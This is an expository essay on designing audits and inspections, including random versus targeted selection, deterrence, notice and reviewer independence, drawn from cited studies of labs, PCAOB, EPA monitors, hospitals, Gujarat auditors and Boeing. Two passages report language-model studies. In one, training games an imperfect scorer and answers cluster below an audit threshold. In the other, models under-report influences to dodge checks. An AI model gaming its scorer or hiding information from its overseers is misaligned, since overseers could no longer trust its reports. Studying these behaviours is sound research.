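Researchers can publish more by taking less care over each paper, a weaker temptation than theft. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated this with 100 laboratories. Labs that put in less effort test more hypotheses but report more false positives (effects that do not exist). The most productive labs are more likely to produce new labs, which inherit their level of effort. Every lab starts with a 5% chance of reporting a false positive when it tests a false hypothesis. Without audits, careless labs took over in 99.8%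 of the simulations, and the false-positive probability rose to 67%.

Barnett and his co-authors then added auditors who examine the whole output of one randomly chosen lab with at least 50 papers and close the lab if its false-positive rate is in the worst third. Auditing 0.59% of all papers prevented the collapse in 18% of simulations, auditing 1.35% in 71%, and auditing 1.94% in 95%.

These rates are low, but the simulation assumes the deterrent effect that a designer would want to measure. After each audit, the audited lab, the lab it came from and the labs that came from it all raise their effort by 5 points on a scale that runs to 100. With 1.35% of papers audited and no such response, 0.4% of simulations avoided the collapse. That rose to 5% when only the audited lab responded and 43% when only those related labs did, so most of the benefit came from labs other than the one audited.

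When no labs were closed, 90% of simulations still avoided the collapse, but only because the simulated labs improve after an audit even if it cannot hurt them. Barnett and colleagues point out that real labs might need the threat of serious consequences.

The auditors also know each lab's true false-positive rate, which no real auditor could. Adding random errors of up to about 20% to their counts did no harm, because they matter less when spread over 50 or more papers. The labs' starting effort mattered much more. When every lab began at 50 instead of 75, which raises the chance of a false positive from about 5% to about 7%, the audits failed in every simulation. Barnett and his co-authors accept that research today may already be in that position, in which case it would need many more audits.

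They estimate that auditing 1.94% of papers would cost $169 per published paper. For research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, this comes to $15.9 million a year for 1,824 audited papers. That is about $8,700 per audited paper, or a month of an auditor's salary. But they also say each auditor would check ten papers a month, which would cost about a tenth as much. The estimate leaves out the cost of setting up and running the system.

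### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

Testing Becker's trade requires varying the review rate while keeping the expected penalty constant, which none of these field studies did. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) did so while training a small language model, a program that writes text. A second program scores the model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. The scorer is imperfect, so the model can raise its score without writing better answers, for example by adding headings and lists.

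An audit in this experiment replaces the score with one from a more reliable scorer. If the original score was too generous by more than a set tolerance, the model also loses the excess multiplied by a fine. Wang and his co-authors audited 2%, 5% or 20% of answers, with fines of 50, 20 and 5, so that the audit probability multiplied by the fine was always 1. Two other language models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than those it gave before this training:

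| Share of answers audited | Fine | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that the preference rate rises by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit probability (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5), whereas Becker's model predicts the same result in all three audited settings. Nearly all of the gain came between audit probabilities of 2% and 5%, but three training runs per setting are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

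The training method partly explains this. Frequent small fines give a steadier signal than rare, very large ones, which let a few answers dominate each update to the model. More audits also make the scores more reliable, which could improve the model without any deterrence. To check this, the researchers audited 5% of answers without imposing fines, which raised the preference rate to only 68.0%. The fines therefore seem to account for most of the gain at that audit rate.

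The experiment cannot show how people would respond to the same rates. A person can read about a large fine and change their behaviour without paying one, whereas this model changes only through the scores it receives in training. It has no savings or career to lose. Even the 2% setting involved about 6,000 audits, far more than any person goes through. The model has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards, so the result may not hold even for larger models. Wang and his co-authors make no claim about real regulators, but they do show that equal expected fines can have different effects on a learner that has to discover the odds from experience. People who haven't been told the odds are partly in that position, though they can also learn from one another.

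The researchers also compared random audits with targeted ones, which checked an answer whenever its score was higher than a second scorer's by more than a fixed amount. Per audit, the two methods improved the answers about equally. The targeted method was meant to check 5% of answers but checked 8.2%, because the scorers disagreed more often as the model changed.

A model can also avoid audits by staying just below a fixed threshold. Economists have found that firms cluster just below the size at which tax enforcement becomes stricter, and Wang and his co-authors looked for the same pattern in the model's answers. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points.

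## Choosing which items to check, and when

A review rate of 20% can mean that every project has a one-in-five chance of review, or that reviewers check the riskiest fifth every year and never look at the rest. Both approaches take the same effort, but the reviewers find different faults and deter different people.

### Four selection rules

Suppose an organisation has 200 projects and can pay for 40 reviews. Forty of the projects look risky because of warning signs such as an inexperienced team, and 12 of those (30%) are faulty, while 16 of the other 160 (10%) are too. For simplicity, assume that reviewers notice every fault in the projects they review.

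| Selection rule | Faults found, on average | Chance of review, risky project | Chance of review, ordinary project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle: everything finished in every fifth week | 5.6, if nobody adjusts to the cycle | 100% in review weeks, otherwise 0% | 100% in review weeks, otherwise 0% |
| Random draw from all projects | 5.6 | 20% | 20% |
| Risk-targeted: all 40 risky projects | 12 | 100% | 0% |
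| Mixture: 20 risky and 20 ordinary projects, drawn by lot | 8 | 50% | 12.5% |

A fixed cycle is easy to plan and limits how long any team goes without a visit. It finds as many faults as a random draw if teams ignore the schedule, but if they keep track of it, anyone who wants to cut corners can do so at no risk in the four weeks between visits.

When checks are drawn at random, any project could be checked in any week. By the inequality in the last section, a penalty of four times the gain is then enough to deter anyone in the organisation who weighs the gain from cheating against the risk of being caught.

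Targeting finds more than twice as many faults. But the 160 ordinary projects have no chance of review, so their 16 faults go undetected, and more may go undetected once teams work out which signs prompt a review. If the signs stop predicting faults, nobody will notice, because reviewers never check projects without them.

The mixture has a random floor, a minimum share of reviews chosen at random so that every item has some chance of selection. It finds four fewer faults than pure targeting, but a penalty of seven times the gain is then enough to deter cheating on ordinary projects, which no penalty would do under pure targeting.

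### Projecting findings to unreviewed work

Reviewers using the mixture would find faults in 8 of their 40 projects on average, or 20%, while the true rate is 14%. The sample rate is too high because half the reviews go to risky projects, which make up only a fifth of all projects.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. A project with a one-in-two chance of selection counts as two projects, and one with a one-in-eight chance counts as eight. If π is a project's chance of selection, then:

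estimated number of faulty projects = sum of 1/π over the faulty projects found

The six faulty risky projects count as 6 × 2 = 12, and the two faulty ordinary ones as 2 × 8 = 16. That makes 28 out of 200, or 14%. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Finding one more faulty ordinary project would raise it by 4 points.

The method requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pure targeting gives items outside the risky group no chance, so its results apply only to that group. Selection by an inspector's judgment usually fails to meet the requirement too, because nobody knows how likely the inspector was to choose a given file.

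People generalize from PCAOB inspection results to a firm's audits as a whole, although the PCAOB warns that its reports are not meant as a balanced report card or an overall rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog calls the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies the most widely used measure of a firm's performance in an inspection.

A fixed cycle gives a fair estimate if the work is the same on review days as on other days. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designed its air-monitoring calendar so that every day of the week came up equally often. This accounts for ordinary weekly variation, but people who know the schedule can still change what they do on monitoring days.

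### What people do with a known schedule

When the PCAOB inspects an audit firm on the three-year cycle, it may review any audit from the three-year window, including some that are only months old and others that are one or two years older. Abbott and Buslepp (2021), in *The impact of the PCAOB triennial inspection process*, compared the recent audits with the older ones. In inspection years, clients reported significantly lower accruals, the part of profit that depends on estimates and timing instead of cash. Managers who want to make their results look better often do it through accruals, so lower accruals suggest a stricter auditor. Abbott and Buslepp attribute the change to extra audit work in those years.

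They also found some evidence that the firms learned this behaviour after the first round of inspections, so a regulator that evaluated a new cycle after one round could miss the problem. Accruals are only an indirect sign of audit quality, but the comparison is between years at firms on the same cycle, so firm size cannot easily explain the difference. In *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that partners at the largest firms similarly concentrate their effort on the audit they expect their firm's inspectors to pick.

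More frequent inspection might reduce this. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2016) compares clients of small and midsize audit firms inspected every year with clients of those inspected every three years. It finds higher audit quality and higher fees among clients of the firms inspected yearly. But those firms have more listed clients, and they may have better staff and charge more regardless of inspection.

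The result held when the study compared matched clients and when it looked separately at firms that moved from the three-year cycle to the yearly one. Both checks strengthen the result, but a firm usually moves because it is growing, and growth can change how it works. The study supports the idea that frequency matters, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to frequency.

Air pollution provides a clearer test, because satellites measured the air on days when the regulator did not. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA uses ground monitors to decide whether each county meets national limits on airborne particles. If a county fails, its factories face stricter rules and the state may lose federal highway money. Many monitors ran only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA published a year ahead.

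*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle pollution around 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's average for the previous month was above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

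It is hard to think of a natural cause for a gap that follows a six-day calendar and grows when a county is close to failing. Zou also found no gap around monitors that ran every day or monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When the authorities retired a monitor, the gap around it closed.

After these monitors were retired, pollution rose on former monitoring days and barely changed on the others. So monitoring had made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, but regulators treated those days as typical.

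Local governments may have helped to arrange the clean days. When they expect bad air, they often issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The schedule seems to have influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings that Zou examined.

At sites monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, so doubling the frequency from one day in six may remove much of the gaming. It probably does not remove all of it, because Zou found a significant gap at the one-in-three sites that were far from any daily monitor.

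The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found dirtier air when monitors were off, but in a different pattern. The evaluators used modelled pollution levels for 2014 to 2020, based partly on satellite data. Fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when one-in-three-day sites were offline and about 4% higher when daily sites were offline. The results for one-in-six-day sites were inconclusive. A second analysis, of individual sites, found significantly worse air during offline periods at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (36%) and 22 of 609 daily sites (4%).

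Zou compared days on the calendar, while the evaluators compared days when a monitor was running with days when it was not. A local agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expects bad air, which would produce a gap even at daily sites. A monitor that broke down in heavy smoke would produce a gap too, without anyone intending it.

The evaluators say their results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. It had already agreed to stop posting the calendar, and stopped in December 2024.

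### Surprise visits to hospitals

An unannounced visit prevents people from preparing, but they can still change their behaviour once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. They watch how staff wash their hands, handle medicines and keep notes, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied patients at 1,984 hospitals who were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Of the 244,787 patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before or after. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% interval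 0.01 to 0.22). At major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% for inspection weeks and 6.41% for the surrounding weeks, an adjusted difference of 0.38 points.

That interval only just excludes zero. As a further check, the researchers reshuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the fall in deaths was larger with the real dates than in 99.5% of the reshuffles.

The cause of the fall is unclear. Infections and most other things inspectors look at did not improve noticeably. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, that the researchers suspect doctors and nurses were more attentive while someone was watching.

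Barnett, Olenski and Jena report that mortality returned to its earlier level after the inspection week. If attention explains the fall in mortality during that week, hospitals can provide better care than they usually do, and even inspectors who arrive without warning see an unusually good week. Healthcare Dive reported that year-round vigilance at large teaching hospitals could mean 3,600 fewer deaths. That is roughly the fall in mortality multiplied by the 900,000 Medicare patients that The Rheumatologist says these hospitals admitted each year. The estimate assumes that staff could stay that alert all year, which the study could not test.

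A visit was still possible in the weeks when none took place, but that possibility did not raise care to the standard of an inspection week. It may have raised care somewhat, but the study couldn't test this because it had no comparison group of hospitals that never expected inspectors. The minimum gap between visits may also weaken the effect, because if inspectors keep to it, a hospital that has just had a visit can expect none for 18 months.

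### When reporting a problem invites a review

Targeting relies on warning signs, and some of the best come from what people report about their own work. This creates a problem if reporting these signs makes a review more likely.

Suppose that every team that reports an incident gets a review, which takes a week of the team's work. A team that hides an incident gets a review only if a random draw selects it, with probability *f*. Reviewers notice the hidden incident half the time, and the penalty for hiding it is equivalent to 20 weeks of work. A team therefore loses *f* × (1 + 0.5 × 20) = 11*f* weeks on average by hiding an incident, and one week by reporting it. Without random reviews, a team loses nothing by hiding, so a team that considers only its expected loss never reports. Reporting becomes no worse for the team than hiding once *f* reaches 1/11, or about 9%. If the organisation reviewed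 only half of the reported incidents, 4.5% would be enough.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study the same incentive in language models. They ask a model to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question influenced its answer. To check a part, they change it three times and count how often the answer changes. They then penalize the model by the squared difference between the influence it reported and the influence they measured.

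Three tests give a noisy measurement, so even an honest report can lose points. If changing a part alters the answer half the time, an honest report of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average when the researchers check it. If they check parts in proportion to the reported influence, a model that reports zero for every part avoids all checks and loses nothing.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chooses the report with the highest expected score. Under proportional checks, it reported 36.9% of the parts as having no influence when they did have some. When the chance of a check did not depend on the report, it always reported truthfully. When only 10% of the checks were chosen without regard to the reports, it still reported truthfully in about 98% of cases. They also tried giving the agent a bonus for each influence reported and checked, but it then claimed influences that did not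 exist.

Five commercial language models made much the same choices when Zhang and colleagues showed them the expected payoff of each report. The models adapted far less to the checking rule when they were given only a description of it. Current models may therefore not exploit such a rule unprompted, though the researchers advise against relying on that.

A 10% floor will not suit every case. If every part of a question changes the answer half the time, the floor has to exceed 25% before honest reporting scores better than hiding everything. With ten tests per part instead of three, about 9% is enough, because noise lowers the scores of honest reports less. By the same logic, an organisation whose reviewers often penalise honest people by mistake needs a larger floor or more careful reviews.

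Choosing what to audit based on what people report does work when people gain by claiming too much. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an agency that pays benefits and announces in advance how often it will audit each type of claim. A dishonest claimant picks the type with the highest payment after subtracting the expected penalty. Suppose someone entitled to $100 can claim $300, and the penalty if caught is $600. Auditing a third of the $300 claims makes the expected penalty $200, which removes the gain from lying. If $100 is the smallest benefit, the agency has no reason to audit $100 claims, because nobody gains by making a false one.

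Das and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agency gains nothing by waiting to see all the claims before setting its audit rates. One assumption is a population so large that no single claim affects the totals. The agency could therefore fix its rates in advance, which is simpler.

Where to direct random reviews depends on how people can gain by being dishonest. Reviewers can concentrate on large claims if people gain by exaggerating, but they have to check some of those who reported nothing if people gain by staying silent.

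### Notice, records, secrecy and the random share

Reviewers should give less notice than people need to change what the review will cover. In Zou's data, large pollution gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories. These factories run at about 60% of capacity, so they can move production from one day to another. Coal plants often run around the clock, so shifting production would be very costly for them. A day's notice could therefore spoil a check on the factories but have little effect on a check on the plants.

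Short notice also makes reviews harder to organise. Zou suggests a random monitoring schedule but doubts that it is practical for monitors that collect particles on a filter, because technicians have to visit each site and send the filter to a laboratory. Automatic monitors avoid this problem because they run all the time. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, they now cost about $22,000 a year each, compared with $41,000 for a filter monitor. There is little reason to sample days when automation makes it this cheap to measure every day.

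Reviewers can give plenty of notice if they examine finished work using records made when the work was done. Suppose a team produces 20 files a year, and a reviewer visits every three years and opens six. If all six come from the latest year, each file from that year has a 30% chance of review and the rest have none. Drawing from all three years gives every file a 10% chance, so no year is exempt, but deterring cheating then takes a larger penalty. If reviewers notice half of the cheating in the files they open, the penalty has to be 19 times the gain instead of about 6 times.

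The team also has to believe that old files might be checked. The PCAOB can already inspect audits from any of the three years, yet Abbott and Buslepp's results suggest that auditors worry mostly about the latest year. Publishing how many inspected files came from each year might change that.

Records are useful only if nobody can alter them later to make the work look better. A PCAOB rule filing in the Federal Register (2024) moves up the deadline for auditors to complete their files, partly to leave less time for improper changes. Records can't adequately show some aspects of work, such as how closely a nurse watched a patient, so reviewers have to observe these as they happen.

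The review rate should be public, for the reasons given in the last section, but the selection should stay secret until notice goes out. When reviewers examine finished work, it is safest to draw the items after the work is done, so that there is no selection to leak while the work is under way. Teams that have just been reviewed should stay in the draw, because otherwise they will know they can't be picked.

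Keeping a schedule secret doesn't work if the people with a reason to cheat still have it. The EPA now aims to share its calendar only with state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories. This keeps it from factories, but Zou's evidence on pollution warnings suggests that some local governments were involved in the gaming. Live results can be as useful to a cheater as a calendar. In 2017, Texas gave a company readings from air monitors at five-minute intervals. According to a press report cited by the Inspector General, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor.

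The share of reviews kept random depends on how well the warning signs work and how large the penalties are. In the example of 200 projects, moving 12 of the 20 reviews of ordinary projects to risky ones would raise the number of faults found from 8 to 10.4. An ordinary project's chance of review would fall to 5%, so the penalty needed to deter cheating there would rise from 7 to 19 times the gain from cheating. Each fault found among the ordinary projects would then count as 20 in the estimated fault rate, moving it by 10 percentage points.

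If the warning signs are poor, choosing reviews at random finds almost as many faults as targeting them. The Deloitte audits that the PCAOB chose for risk in 2023, for example, were deficient no more often than the others it inspected. A designer who is unsure how good the signs are could start with half of the reviews random and reduce that share only if the targeted half keeps finding clearly more faults. With 20 reviews a year in each half, distinguishing a fault rate of 30% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence would take about two years.

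## Choosing who reviews and who pays them

A reviewer can notice a fault and still leave it out of the report. The formula *r* × *s* assumes that this never happens. Write *h* for the probability that a reviewer reports a fault that he or she has noticed. Then:

chance of exposing the fault = *r* × *s* × *h*

Halving *h* therefore weakens both detection and deterrence as much as halving the review rate.

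Independence matters more as reviews become rarer, because fewer other reviews can correct a lenient one. Suppose 30% of reviewers would keep quiet about a serious fault and the rest would always find and report it. A single reviewer would keep quiet in 30% of cases, but three reviewers chosen separately would all keep quiet in less than 3%. Frequent reviews also make it easier to spot a lenient reviewer, because someone can compare the reports. But extra reviews don't help if the organisation picks all three reviewers for their leniency.

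### How reviewers come to depend on the people they review

An organisation that selects its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. This can bias the results even if everyone is honest, because reviewers differ in strictness and the strict ones get less work. An organisation that pays the reviewer directly can also bargain over the fee, or withhold payment until it likes the report.

The hope of repeat business can influence a reviewer more than the fee for any one review. Suppose a reviewer earns $5,000 a year in profit from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years. If an honest, critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, it costs the reviewer an expected 0.6 × 5 × $5,000 = $15,000, or three years' profit. Other potential clients may also hear about the report and go elsewhere.

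Career ties work in a similar way. A reviewer employed by the organisation depends on it for promotion, and an outsider may hope for a job there. An organisation can also limit what an honest reviewer achieves by deciding which files the reviewer may open or whether anyone else can read the report.

### The Gujarat experiment

Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat combined several of these pressures. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

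Regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

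- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. These colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so they did not compete for the same clients.
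- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for dust in boiler smoke, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

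Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. For dust, however, auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Where the new rules applied, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

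Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and air pollution didn't change significantly. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, which is at the edge of statistical significance. Duflo and her co-authors think the extreme readings were genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also very dirty.

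The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in less than 10% of cases when a reading was under 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to more honest reports mainly where they expected the regulator to act on them.

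Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The benefit estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Which parts of the reform can be separated

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because every plant under the new rules got all three from the start. The sample was too small to test each one on its own.

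Accuracy pay is easier to assess because it began a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started. Reported pollution at the other plants did not jump. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise its timing, so another change that year at the plants under the new rules could also explain the jump.

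There is weaker evidence that the repeat readings had an effect of their own. When the colleges began checking plants under the old rules, audit firms with a recently checked client became more accurate at other old-rule plants. They seem to have realised that nobody was exempt from checks any more.

Higher income alone does not explain the results, because firms that worked under both sets of rules reported differently under each, even though they had the same income to spend on all their audits. The three-year limit and the threat of losing certification don't explain the difference either, since they applied to every plant. Those two safeguards, at least as Gujarat enforced them, were not enough to produce honest reports.

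### When accountants reviewed one another

A reviewer can depend on the people under review without being paid to lie. PCAOB's *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech on the history of American audit regulation, describes how that regulation moved from a fairly hands-off policy to supervised self-regulation, in which accountants reviewed one another, and then to oversight by a body independent of the profession.

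The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, founded a section for firms with listed clients in 1977. One of the section's main programmes was peer review, in which other accountants tested a firm's quality-control system. A separate body, the Public Oversight Board, supervised it. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the board voted in January 2002 to disband and ceased to exist that May (Public Oversight Board, 2002). Congress created the PCAOB later that year.

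Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, examined 1,001 of these peer reviews from 1997 to 2003. Firms were reviewed every three years and could choose a team picked by the AICPA, a team from an association of accounting firms, or another single firm they selected themselves. They chose a single firm in 914 cases. The AICPA banned any two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no cases of this.

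Reviewing firms gave milder opinions when they did not compete with the firm under review, for instance because their offices were more than 50 miles apart. A firm could therefore improve its chances of a good opinion by choosing a distant reviewer. The nearby reviewers weren't necessarily right, though, since a competitor may gain from finding fault. Teams picked by the AICPA were also more likely to give unfavourable opinions, but there were only 14 such reviews.

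The rules also barred reviewers from testing any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, which ruled out some of the audits most likely to contain serious faults.

Even so, clients learned something useful from the reviews. An audit firm's number of listed clients rose by 3.5% on average in the year after a clean opinion and fell by 6.8% after one of the two worst grades. Hilary and Lennox found no such pattern in the year before the opinion. Clients also responded to weaknesses they could not have seen themselves. Audit firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients whose accounts the SEC had found materially misleading.

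Clients reacted to the faults that reviewers reported, so we can learn little from their reactions about the faults that reviewers missed or left out. Only 41 of the 1,001 firms received one of the two worst grades. Serious weaknesses may have been rare, or reviewers may have been reluctant to report them.

Moving reviews from the AICPA to the PCAOB made reviewers more independent but delayed or prevented the publication of some findings. The AICPA published its opinions when reviews were complete, whereas the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality-control system confidential if the firm fixes the problems in time. Hilary and Lennox argue that publishing these criticisms immediately would give firms a stronger commercial reason to do good work.

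### Did investors trust the new inspectors more?

*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) tested whether investors trusted company accounts more after PCAOB inspections began. The study measured how far a company's share price moved in the three days around its annual results, relative to how much its profits differed from analysts' forecasts. If investors trust the accounts more, a difference of the same size should move the price further.

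The PCAOB carried out limited inspections of the four largest audit firms in 2003 and began full inspections in 2004. Gipper and his co-authors compared these firms' clients with foreign companies that also listed shares in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. Before the inspections, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the clients' share prices by about 3.7%. In the most cautious of the main estimates, the new regime raised this to about 4.4%, an increase of almost 20%. The effect became clearer after the full inspections and was concentrated in profitable companies, whose earnings are usually a better guide to the future.

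Foreign companies are an imperfect comparison because American events may affect them differently. Smaller audit firms allow a better comparison because the PCAOB spread their first inspections over three years. Gipper and colleagues compared clients of small American auditors that had been inspected with clients of those still waiting. Price reactions again became stronger after inspection. The staggered start makes it harder to attribute the change to other reforms in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, most of which took effect at different times.

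These results show that investors trusted accounts more under the new regime, but not that independence was the reason. The PCAOB also had stronger enforcement powers, and it inspected large firms every year instead of every three years. Investors' trust is also only an indirect sign of better audits. Two of the three researchers had worked with the PCAOB, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an economic adviser. They disclose this in the paper and say the PCAOB did not fund the study.

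### Leaving certification to Boeing's staff

Regulators sometimes let an organisation's own employees do the checking. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) Organization Designation Authorization programme, authorised organisations can carry out certification work on the agency's behalf, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. The employees who do this work act for the regulator, but their employer pays them and controls their careers.

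Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and several inquiries examined how Boeing and the FAA had certified the design. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded that the FAA knew too little about the flight-control software involved in the crashes to assess its certification independently. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who did certification work for the FAA. In 2020, a US House committee concluded that some Boeing employees in this role had failed to pass important safety information to the FAA.

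Checking each finished aircraft is a separate job from approving the design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA took back the job of issuing these certificates from Boeing's staff for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of problems with production quality.

From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production (FAA, 2025). The arrangement ended on 17 July 2026, when the agency announced that Boeing could again issue the certificates for all aircraft of both types under FAA oversight (FAA, 2026). The agency based this decision on eight months of data, which showed "comparable production quality findings" whichever side issued the certificates, according to American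 Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*.

Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare two sets of inspectors, because both check aircraft from the same production line. If the FAA had found many more problems in its own weeks, it would have had reason to suspect that Boeing's staff were letting them through. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and had a strong reason to be careful while the FAA was deciding whether to restore Boeing's powers. In a stricter test, FAA inspectors would re-examine, without warning, a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing's staff had passed. Such checks are more important now that there are no FAA weeks to compare with Boeing's.

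### What insiders do better

Boeing's staff know the aircraft, and a visiting inspector may take weeks to learn what they already know. They can also see the work under way and act on a problem before the next stage hides it. LSE Business Review's *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it* (2016) describes a common argument that replacing accountants with government inspectors gives up expertise to gain independence. Independence doesn't guarantee a thorough review, as the adviser in the Nimrod aircraft case, discussed under safety cases, illustrates.

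Suppose insiders check every item, notice 80% of faults and report 30% of those they notice. They expose 24% of all faults. Now suppose outsiders check 5% of items, notice half of the faults in those items and report every fault they notice. They expose only 2.5%. Replacing the insiders with these outsiders would be a serious mistake, even though the outsiders are more honest.

Outsiders can do more good by checking the insiders. If occasional re-checks lead insiders to report 60% of the faults they notice instead of 30%, the share of faults exposed rises from 24% to 48%. The faults that outsiders find directly add very little. This arrangement depends on insiders believing that a re-check could expose them and that they would suffer for hiding a fault. It doesn't help with faults that insiders fail to recognise, so outsiders need enough expertise to look for those too.

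### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee from a central pool | The organisation bargaining over the fee or withholding it | The organisation can still choose a mild reviewer |
| Rotation after a few years | Long relationships with one organisation | Reviewers still want to seem lenient to the next client |
| Assignment by lot | The organisation choosing a mild reviewer | Reviewers can still take bribes, hope for a job or do too little work |
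| Random re-checks | Reviewers filing false reports without risk | Re-checkers may collude with reviewers or share their blind spots |

Combining these remedies reduces how much a reviewer must stand to lose when caught. If one report in five gets a re-check that always exposes a false report, the reviewer who would lose $15,000 by being honest must stand to lose at least $75,000 when caught. Under a three-year limit, a reviewer in the first year has only two more years of business at stake, so honesty costs $6,000 and the loss when caught needs to be only $30,000. In the final year, honesty loses the reviewer no future business from this client. The calculation leaves out the reviewer's reputation with other clients, which may explain why rotation achieved so little in Gujarat.

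Assigning reviewers at random and paying them a fixed fee removes the $15,000 loss, because their future work no longer depends on pleasing anyone. A reviewer can still save money by inventing the results. Doing the Gujarat audits properly cost about 26,000 rupees ($520) more than skipping the visits and measurements. If nobody re-checks the work, a randomly assigned auditor can keep that money. With a 20% chance of a re-check, a loss of $2,600 when caught would offset the saving on average.

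Pooled payment does not require public money. Listed companies provide most of the PCAOB's funding, for example. Companies can fund the pool as long as none of them can change a reviewer's pay based on whether it likes the report.

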